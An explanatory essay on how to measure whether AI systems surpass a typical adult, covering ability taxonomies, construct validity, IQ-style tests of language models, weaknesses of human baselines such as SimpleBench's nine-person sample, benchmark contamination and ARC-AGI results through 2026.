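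Few existing tests meet these requirements. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announced the framework, lists learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these faculties. The example profiles in the framework describe hypothetical systems.

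### Practical skills and job tasks

One could list what people do instead of their mental abilities. O*NET, a database of American occupations, breaks hundreds of jobs down into activities and tasks, and researchers often use it to estimate how AI will affect employment. Such a list is clearly relevant in practice, and Burnell and colleagues themselves insist that testing cognitive abilities is no substitute for trying a system on the work it will do.

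Job tasks are much less suitable for comparing AI with a typical person. Most adults have trained for only one or two occupations, so the median adult would fail at most specialist tasks in the database, such as preparing company accounts or setting a fracture. A system could beat that median on nearly every specialist task and still be worse than the specialists at each one. Everyday skills, such as following a recipe or planning a trip, avoid this problem, but each draws on several abilities at once.

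Edwin Fleishman's taxonomy connects the two kinds of list by having experts rate which abilities each task needs. He designed it for human workers, and much of it covers physical and motor abilities. Prunty and colleagues tried the same approach with abilities that also apply to AI.

### A profile study of workplace abilities

In their study, published in August 2026, Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities and wrote a scale for each, from 0 (a test item does not need this ability) to 5 (it needs a very high level). They collected 19,535 items from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much of each ability every item needs. The models' ratings did not agree for two of the abilities, attention and remembering to do things later, so the researchers dropped both. They merged the remaining 16 into eight, because items that needed one ability often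 needed certain others too.

Their statistical model estimates a system's abilities from its pattern of right and wrong answers. For each ability that an item needs, the model computes

margin = system's capability − item's demand

and then turns the combined margins into a chance of success. Both quantities are on a logarithmic scale, so each extra level of demand multiplies the difficulty by the same factor. The method of combining gives extra influence to the weakest ability. For example, suppose an item needs language at level 2 and planning at level 3, and a system has capabilities of 4 and 2. Its margins are +2 and −1. A plain average of 0.5 would give it a 62% chance of success (taking the model's constant term as zero), but the researchers' rule gives a combined margin of about −0.36 and a chance of 41%. The model is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a broad guess about each capability,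 updates the guess on the answers and reports a range of plausible values.

Prunty and colleagues profiled three Google and three OpenAI models. The highest average scores were for factual memory (5.6), social cognition (4.1) and language (4.0). The lowest were for action planning (2.0), instrumental reasoning (1.2) and object permanence (0.3). Instrumental reasoning is roughly reasoning about causes and the uses of things, and object permanence is knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight, like a cup in a cupboard. All six profiles had a similar shape. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system overall, scored 4.25 on planning, and the next best scored 2.37.

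The difference in planning between systems is better supported than the ranking of abilities within a system. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that level 4 on one ability is as demanding as level 4 on another, so the gap between a score of 5.6 for memory and 0.3 for object permanence may partly reflect how they wrote the scales. The estimates for the three weakest abilities were also the hardest to separate from the others. The battery is mostly text, and the models had no tools. The researchers showed that their method can recover the abilities of simulated systems, but those systems followed the same statistical model as the method, so this does not show that real systems follow it. No people took the battery, so none of the scores can be called superhuman or subhuman.

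The study also asked 410 employees which abilities their work needs. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures were the most needed for nearly every activity, from analysing data to managing people. As a result, the ranking of the six systems hardly changed between activities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18. That stability depends on the systems having similar profiles, so it shouldn't be expected when one of the candidates is a person.

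### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

A list of abilities is useful only if its tests have good construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that consistent scores are necessary for construct validity but not sufficient. For example, a bathroom scale gives consistent readings but doesn't measure height.

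Psychologists validate a test for a particular population, and it may not be valid for another. A mathematics test full of long word problems measures mathematics in fluent readers, but it partly measures reading in people still learning the language. Under measurement invariance, test-takers with equal ability have equal expected scores whichever group they belong to, so this problem does not arise. In the item model from earlier, invariance requires the same intercept and loading in both groups.

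In an invented example, a test of repeating digits has a loading of 2 for both people and machines, and an intercept of 5 for people. A person whose working memory is one standard deviation above average has an expected score of 7. A machine that can look back at the digits while answering might have an intercept of 12, so with the same working memory its expected score would be 14. Anyone who interpreted that score using the human intercept would conclude that the machine's working memory was 4.5 standard deviations above average.

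Checking for invariance in AI is difficult because estimating loadings takes answers from many test-takers. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed whether a language model counts as one test-taker or as a whole population. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals. The clearest failures so far involve personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that factor analysis of models' answers does not recover the five personality traits found in people, and that rewording the prompt can practically reverse a model's profile. These results don't carry over directly to ability tests, but *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, warns that high scores on human cognitive tests often come from exploiting statistical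 patterns in the questions. Such scores would fail to measure the intended ability for a different reason.

### Language models on an IQ test

*The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) tested ten language models on parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the standard IQ test for adults. The test's index scores average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Two clinical psychologists graded the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

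The six models that could process images scored 64 to 89 points higher on the verbal tests than on the perceptual ones. According to the test's norms, about 0.2% of people have gaps like these. GPT-4o scored 141 for verbal comprehension, which covers vocabulary, general knowledge and similarities between words, and 150 for working memory. It scored 58 for perceptual reasoning, which involves completing visual patterns, fitting shapes together and noticing what is missing from a picture. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the perceptual tests, with 81, or the 10th percentile. The other five, including GPT-4o, were below the 1st percentile.

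None of the models received an overall IQ, because that score requires processing-speed tests. The researchers left those tests out because they saw no faithful way to give them to a model. GPT-4o's three index scores average 116. A fairly bright adult could get the same average, but it does not describe GPT-4o's abilities.

The working-memory score is also misleading. A person hears the digits once and must remember them, whereas a model has them in its input the whole time. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conversions gave the models this kind of advantage. Other conversions disadvantaged the models by leaving in spoken instructions such as "Listen", to which some models replied that they could not hear. The test also stops at nine digits. All ten models repeated that many, as can 17.5% of people in their late twenties, so the test cannot distinguish a model that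 could repeat ten digits from one that could repeat a thousand.

The newest results of this kind are in a follow-up study, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026). Its scores on the human test are still for models from 2024. For later models, the researchers built the AIQ Benchmark, which has 428 new items modelled on the Wechsler tests, with sequences of up to 1,600 digits. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every memory item and 99.5% of the vocabulary items. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the algebra and visual tests.

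| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Matching algebra puzzles in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Completing visual patterns | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

Recent models have improved at organising what is in a picture, an ability that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues call "largely stagnant" and suspect is held back by a basic limit in how developers build these models. In their own figures, accuracy at finding the missing part barely moved in the earlier models but then rose to almost 80%, and the gap between algebra in words and in pictures disappeared. The visual tests have fewer than 50 items each, so the last figures could be off by ten points or more, but the trend is clear. The extreme split of 2024 describes 2026 models poorly. We can't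 tell from the new scores how Gemini 3.1 Pro compares with people, because the researchers set the scale by the performance of other models.

### The same puzzle in words and in pictures

A model with a very low perceptual score may be poor at reasoning or poor at reading images. Giving it the same kind of puzzle in pictures and in text helps to show which. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used both formats for three classic tests on ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. One test used matrix puzzles in the style of Raven's. People solve about 81% of the picture version, but nine volunteers solved only about 44% of a version made of letters and symbols. The models, by contrast, did better with text than with pictures.

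In another test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer hold one. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. Adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information.

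Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering and models have trouble using information they already have. The conclusion about models doesn't quite fit GPT-5's result. If GPT-5 were bad at keeping track of boxes, it should have stayed bad when given a text description, so the problem was more likely in reading the picture. Either way, a test of working memory in people was measuring something else in the models. On the text versions, the best models matched or beat the human range on all three tests. The human groups were very small, so the exact range means little, but a comparison based only on the picture versions would have badly underrated the models' reasoning.

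### Human categories with new tests

Sühr and colleagues would build tests for AI from scratch. Researchers would first find out how models differ, then define abilities or traits that fit those differences, some of which might have no human counterpart. They could also run experiments that are impossible with people, such as asking the same model the same question with the answers in a different order, or giving several models the same extra training before a test. Chollet points out that developers can game human tests by building their own solutions into a program, as Thomas Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY.

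One way to find AI-specific abilities would be to apply factor analysis to AI test scores, as researchers did with human scores to develop CHC theory. Haznitrama and colleagues did this for 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a general factor. Sühr and colleagues caution that such a factor may simply reflect how much computing power and data went into training.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) scales its test against small language models instead of a human reference group. The most successful reference model, Qwen3-14B, certified 51 of the 151 items. A scale like this could still work after AI has surpassed people at everything they can do, but it can't show where a typical person falls until people take the test.

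The main argument against using only AI-specific tests is that people who ask whether a system is smarter than a typical person want to know how well it remembers, reasons, sees and understands others, because they rely on these abilities in one another. Burnell and colleagues also defend human categories on the ground that they describe what a system accomplishes without specifying how, so a machine can count as remembering a conversation even if it has nothing like a hippocampus.

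The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the objections are mostly to human tests and the reply defends human categories. An evaluator can keep the categories and write new test items that are hard enough that the best models don't all get full marks, but easy enough for people to attempt. DeepMind's list is the better starting point because it lists attention and metacognition separately, but evaluators using it need to test explicitly for basic abilities that every adult shares, such as object permanence. Reasoning tests should have text and picture versions, scored separately. If a model fails only the picture version, the failure should count under perception alone, because counting it under reasoning as well would penalise the same weakness twice.

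## Measuring the people

Once the tests are ready, the evaluator has to find people to take them, and the choice of people can decide the outcome. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. According to CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, specialists answer about 65% correctly in their own field, while experts from other fields manage 34%. A model that scored 50% would be below one group of highly educated people and above the other. (The best models have since passed both, and Gemini 3 Pro had reached 91.9% by April 2026.)

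### Which people to compare with

| Reference group | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Median adult | Is the system ahead of a typical person? |
| Median educated adult | Is it ahead of a typical person with a certain amount of schooling? |
| Experts | Can it match people who are trained for this task? |
| Best of a group | Can anyone in the group still beat it? |
| Pooled answers of a group | Can it match what the group achieves together? |

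Only the first row is relevant to whether a system is smarter than a typical person. But the median adult is a poor comparison on a test like GPQA Diamond, because most adults have never studied the material and would mostly guess. Experts are a more informative comparison, but their reported scores vary. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the specialists' average at about 70%, five points above CodeSOTA's figure.

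The best score in a group depends on the group's size. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of nine people will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A system that beats everyone in a small sample may therefore lose to several people in a larger one.

Pooling people's answers raises the standard further. Suppose nine people each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote will be right about 90% of the time, and at least one of the nine will be right on practically every question. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Still, the claim that "humans can solve" every task in a test may be true of a group even if almost nobody in it could solve them all. For instance, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*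 lists one puzzle game that people solved in only 2 of 12 plays.

### The educated adult as the standard

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They want to cover a wide range of people, but also to learn how well a system will cope with real situations. These often require knowledge and skills that people fully develop only in adulthood, typically with the help of formal education. Participants would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI.

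The education requirement makes "typical" a higher standard. How much higher depends on how well the excluded adults would have scored and on how many there are, which varies greatly between countries. In the extreme case where it excludes the lowest-scoring fifth of adults, the median of the rest is the 60th percentile of all adults, about a quarter of a standard deviation above the overall median. If it excludes the lowest-scoring half, the new median is the 75th percentile, about two-thirds of a standard deviation above. The real shift would be smaller, since many people who left school early would score well.

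If more educated adults tend to score higher on a test, a system that beats the median for adults with at least a secondary education also beats the median for all adults. A system that falls slightly short of the educated median might still be ahead of the typical adult. Requiring a secondary education is therefore reasonable for a claim that AI has overtaken people, but it can make a system look further behind than it is. The verdict should name the group as "a typical adult with at least a secondary education".

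For each of their ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. They describe a system above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample, which is true only of each faculty separately. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would be below the median on all ten. We could therefore be sure only that a system just above every median outperforms about 9% of the sample on every faculty. Equally few people would be above the median on all ten, so most of the sample would not meet this standard.

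Their highest standard is the 99th percentile on every faculty. They prefer it to the sample's best score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Estimating the 99th percentile still requires a big sample. With 100 people, it depends on the best one or two, whereas with 1,000 people about ten score above it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also chose an educated standard, the "well-educated adult". They mean the capabilities such people frequently have, rather than everything that all educated people know between them. However, their table of total scores includes GPT-4 and GPT-5 but no people, and many graduates could not answer some of the sample questions, such as what shape the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule has or what role the Guardian Council plays in Iran. GPT-5's total of 57% therefore does not mean that it has 57% of a well-educated adult's abilities. To find out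 how it compares, someone would have to give the same tasks to a group of well-educated adults.

### What published human scores leave out

Most human baselines are much less careful than the one Burnell and colleagues propose. Romero and colleagues write that AI researchers tend to test whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found widespread faults in human baselines, including small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and scores with no statement of uncertainty. As a remedy, Romero and colleagues propose estimating how the whole world's population would do on the same questions as the models.

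*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later checked for such omissions in 101 papers that had introduced benchmarks with questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it came from. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful, but readers have no way of checking.

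Reporting standards could fix much of this with little extra work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for AI companies' reports on chemical and biological evaluations, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how evaluators recruited them and what resources the participants could use. It also asks evaluators to report any differences between the human and AI tests and, if they have no human baseline, to explain why.

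### Nine people on SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations with more than 200 six-option multiple-choice questions, including some trick questions. Its website reports a human score of 83.7%, based on a "small sample of nine participants". In the November 2025 rankings, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4%. In June 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko, Claude Fable was the top model with 81.9%. The website presented this as a human lead, although the gap was only 1.8 points.

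Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the maker of a web browser, has more detail about the nine people. They were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 questions chosen at random. The highest human score on the leaderboard was 95.4%. (That isn't a possible score on exactly 25 questions, so either the number of questions varied slightly or the SimpleBench team calculated the score in some other way.)

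The nine individual scores are not available, but a rough 95% confidence interval needs only their standard deviation, *s*:

average ± 2.31 × *s* ÷ √9

The 2.31 is the usual multiplier for nine observations. If one of the nine people scored 95.4%, *s* must be at least 4.4 points, which is what it would be if the other eight all had the same score. Luck alone would normally produce more variation than that. If everyone's long-run average were 83.7%, their scores on 25 questions would have a standard deviation of about 7.4 points.

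| Standard deviation of the nine scores | 95% interval for the human average |
|---|---|
| 4.4 points (smallest possible) | 80.3% to 87.1% |
| 7.4 points (luck alone) | 78.0% to 89.4% |
| 10 points | 76.0% to 91.4% |
| 15 points | 72.2% to 95.2% |

Claude Fable's 81.9% is inside all of these intervals, so it did not show that people were still ahead. Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September 2026 has Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. These scores are higher than the people's, but they are also inside every interval. By November, the SimpleBench team had crossed out the claim on its website that people outperform every model. That was the right correction, but scores from nine people aren't enough to show that the models have overtaken the average person either.

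A small sample is enough to detect a large difference. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, far below even the widest interval for the human average in the table. Nine people became too few only when models' scores came close to that average. With 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would be about 0.6 points either side of the average.

The highest human score, 95.4%, is even weaker evidence. If all nine people were equally good, we would expect the luckiest to score about 95%. The top score therefore doesn't show that anyone in the group was better than the others, let alone that a person could get 95% of the whole test right.

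These intervals also assume that the nine people are a random sample of the population of interest. No formula can correct for testing only native English speakers who agreed to take part. Recruiting more people in the same way would narrow the intervals, but the sample would still be unrepresentative.

The people and the models also received different instructions. Tabbit reports that the participants were warned about wordplay and other traps. The standard prompt for models, quoted in Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, includes instructions to think step by step and pick the most realistic answer, but no warning about traps. Extra reminders about traps considerably changed older models' scores, so the warning may have given the people an advantage.

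### How the conditions change the human score

Kang and colleagues measured how much testing conditions affect people's accuracy by giving 153 people questions about images from ten benchmarks. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after it. In the main study, average accuracy was 66.9% when people glimpsed the image and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time with the image. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people in the harder condition, but only six did in the easier one.

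They recommend the easier condition as the standard, because it is closest to how models take these tests and participants agreed most often on the answers. But even this condition can understate people's abilities. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, while participants in the new study averaged at most 60.6%, despite having only two options to choose from. The two studies used different sets of questions, so the comparison is approximate. Much of the gap is probably because the new participants couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens.

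The number of answer options has a large effect too. On 192 of the questions, people in the easier condition scored 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original two to five. Most of that drop is due to guessing. If people know some of the answers and guess the rest, then

score = share known + chance of a lucky guess × (1 − share known)

A guess had a 50% chance of being right with two options and about a 25% chance with the original ones. After correcting for guessing, people knew an estimated 47% of the answers with two options and 44% with the original ones, which is almost the same share. A human score from a two-option test therefore shouldn't be compared with a model's score on a four-option version.

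**Unfamiliar formats** can lower the human score even if both sides get identical questions. For example, volunteers in a study by Haznitrama and colleagues did much worse on matrix puzzles made of letters and symbols than people do on the picture version. Burnell and colleagues' rule of giving both sides the same format would be unfair to people if that format was text that only a machine can read easily. Practice questions and testing both sides in both formats would help.

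**Tools** raise scores, and they can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues point out that a memory test about historical events becomes a test of searching if the AI can use the internet. They say human participants should have at least the same tools as the AI. SimpleBench's participants could use pen and paper, which seems fair when models can write out their reasoning before answering.

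**Time limits** penalise people who are slow but accurate. SimpleBench's participants were asked to spend about three minutes on each question, or 75 minutes for 25 questions, which is long enough for some to get tired. A generous limit with breaks is better for measuring reasoning, and the evaluator can measure speed separately.

**Effort and pay** matter because people don't always try their best on a test that has no consequences. A fixed payment for finishing encourages participants to hurry, while a bonus for correct answers encourages them to take care. Suppose nine people in ten average 85% on a six-option test, and the tenth clicks at random, scoring about 17%. The group's average falls to 78%, which is enough to put people behind an AI they would otherwise narrowly beat. The median hardly changes, which is another reason to use it.

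Evaluators often use attention checks, simple questions that anyone paying attention would get right, to exclude careless participants. In the main online study by Kang and colleagues, 84 of the 100 participants passed all eight checks, and the other 16 failed one or two. Such checks should be separate from the test, because excluding people for wrong answers to the test questions would raise the human average and remove some people who were trying hard but found the test difficult.

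**Dropouts** can have the same effect. If 100 people start a test and the 20 who find it hardest give up, the remaining 80 might average 80%. If the other 20 had finished with an average of 50%, the average for all 100 would have been 74%. An evaluator who reports only the finishers would therefore overstate the human score by six points.

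## Separating recall from reasoning about new problems

Even with a good test and a good human baseline, a right answer doesn't show how the test-taker reached it. A child who answers 5,050 when asked to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 may have noticed that they form 50 pairs, each adding up to 101, or she may have read the story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss doing it. Unless she noticed the pairs herself, her answer gives us no reason to expect that she will cope with the next unfamiliar sum.

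In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggests that an AI smarter than an individual person would have to be better at dealing with completely new problems. He adds that "having data from humans solving roughly the same problems does not count". This condition is hard for a language model to meet, because its training data includes people's solutions to an enormous number of problems.

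### How stored knowledge can pass for reasoning

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Benchmarks that researchers publish online tend to end up there, often with their answers. If a model has memorised the answers to some items and has to work out the rest, then

score = share memorised + share it can work out × (1 − share memorised)

A model that has memorised 30% of a test's items and can work out half of the others scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%, although its success rate on new items is 50%. Deleting exact copies of the items from the training data helps only partly, because a translation of an item or a worked solution to a very similar problem can also reveal the answer.

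Wide knowledge makes recall harder to separate from reasoning, because a model that has learned methods for millions of problems rarely gets an exam question that none of them fits. Using a learned method is legitimate, as it is when a doctor recognises a disease at a glance, but it tells us little about what the model will do when no learned method works. Whether a problem is new also depends on who is solving it, so the same question can test reasoning in a person and recall in a model.

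### Held-out and altered problems

The simplest precaution is to keep test items unpublished, which prevents a model from memorising the answers, at least for a while. Evaluators must send the questions to a company's servers to test its commercial model, so some may eventually leak. For its newest ARC test, the ARC Prize Foundation therefore keeps one set of 55 games for commercial models and guards another 55 more closely for its own competition. Even when the items stay secret, a model may have been trained on similar ones.

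Another method is to alter a known problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of GSM8K's elementary-school math problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Accuracy fell by up to about nine percentage points, depending on the model. They then added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the added clause says that five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. On problems like this, accuracy fell by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, the least affected model, and by about 65 for the most affected.

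Memorised answers can't explain the larger fall, because the smaller one already measures the effect of changing names and numbers. More likely, the models learned to use every number they were given, since nearly every number in a school problem is needed. Irrelevant details can mislead people too, so the result doesn't show that the models reasoned worse than people. The result is also two years old, and newer models do very well on the much stricter tests of novelty described below.

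### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) uses a small demonstration to show how training examples shape where a model fails. He trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. An ordinary program solved a million random boards, and Bhatia wrote each board and its solution as a sentence, with 16 symbols for the starting board, one for each move and a full stop at the end. The model learned to predict the next symbol in the solutions.

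The model then solved all but two of 3,000 new random boards, and in 2,996 cases it made exactly the moves that the program would have made. It can't have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. Yet it failed on a board that was one move from being solved, and on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. Both times it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It gave its first wrong move on each board a probability of over 97%.

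This happens because random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would probably include none. The training data did contain the right final move a million times, since every solution passes through a board that is one move from the end, but that move always came after a long run of others.

The model learned a procedure that works on trillions of boards but fails on boards its training examples didn't cover. It clearly didn't memorise the answers, but it would also be wrong to say it understands the puzzle, because a person who could solve the hard boards would find the easy ones trivial.

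Bhatia's result also shows that held-out items can miss a model's weaknesses. His 3,000 test boards were new, but they came from the same random process as the training boards, so the 99.9% score did not reveal the failure. Frontier models train on far more varied data and may not share this particular weakness. To find the weaknesses they do have, evaluators need problems that differ in kind from the training examples.

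### Invented rules in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Evaluators can create such problems by inventing new rules. If the evaluator states the rule, a model can often apply it by a familiar method, such as substituting numbers into a formula. The problem is harder if the test-taker has to discover the rule.

Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle has its own rule, so test-takers can't simply recall one from an earlier puzzle. They see a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. They have to work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each grid contains several rectangles, and the rule is to keep only the one with a hole in it and paint it the colour of the smallest rectangle.

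ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A rule may involve several steps, or symbols whose meaning the test-taker must work out. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The foundation tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable.

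*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. For years, training language models on more text increased their stored knowledge but made little difference to their scores. The breakthrough came with models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. This is some evidence that the puzzles measured something other than stored knowledge.

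### Games without instructions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a few controls, which may include five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must experiment to learn what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

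The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also wanted every game to be different from the others, so they checked whether one program could solve two games while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

The foundation tested the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. 486 people tried 414 candidate games, with ten people on each. A game qualified if at least two of the ten completed every level, so a typical person may well fail some of the games.

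The score depends on how many actions the AI takes to complete each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. This penalises trying things at random. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and gets stuck on the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 25%. The total score is the average over all the games.

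The human baseline for each level is based only on people who completed it. The foundation ranks them by how few actions they took and uses the middle person's count, or the higher of the middle two. If four out of ten people completed a level, the baseline is the third-best result of the ten. Someone who matched the baseline on four levels of a five-level game but got stuck on the last would score only 67%. A typical person would therefore score below 100%, though the published figures don't show by how much.

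In another respect, the scoring favors machines. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions count, so a model can think between moves with no time limit. The people were asked to finish after 20 minutes on a game.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows how quickly scores rose. Most of the figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* page and the foundation's papers.

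| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (best version) | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 (best version) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
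| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-setup scores for November are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, who reports the foundation's December results.

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. Neither setup gives hints about the games. A person remembers the last few minutes of play without writing anything down, so I think the adapted setup is the fairer test of reasoning. The standard setup also tests the useful but separate skill of taking notes.

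ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It also wrote compact notes in its own algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were and which moves should come next. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but they did not on this test. The model was much more expensive, however. Its best run in the standard setup cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or about $475 per game, compared with roughly $13 to pay a person to try one.

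### Whether training for the format spoils the test

Even if ARC's designers keep their test items private, a developer can still train a model on similar ones. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the developer could have a model make up new puzzles and solve them, use a program to check the solutions, and train the model on the reasoning that led to right answers. Repeating the process can produce millions of practice puzzles, enough that little in the real test would be new to the model.

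The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt neither explained them nor mentioned ARC. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the score was due to that training.

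Results from the foundation's 2026 contest suggest that specialised preparation can raise scores a lot. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public contest leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model, had a similar score a year earlier (ARC Prize, 2025), although the comparison is rough because the two were tested on different sets of puzzles. A model as small as Faisal's is very unlikely to have broad reasoning ability.

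*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, using a freely available model on modest hardware. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents test guesses with a few actions at a time and record in files which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but part of the credit belongs to the person who worked out how an agent should play such games.

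*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same issue. Its software has a model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games without this software and 95.35% with it. The second figure is inflated, because the researchers reran games with low scores and kept the better result. But they did not change the model itself, so it must already have had much of the ability to work out the rules but lacked a good way of organising the work.

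Software that helps a model on some games doesn't always help it on others. In the foundation's tests, software that researchers had developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the software.

Training for a format weakens the test but doesn't make it worthless. Someone who has done a thousand crosswords still has to solve the next one, and a model that has practised on coloured grids still has to find a rule it hasn't seen before. But after that practice, a high score is no longer evidence that the solver could cope with a different kind of puzzle. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so success on one format was a poor guide to success on the next.

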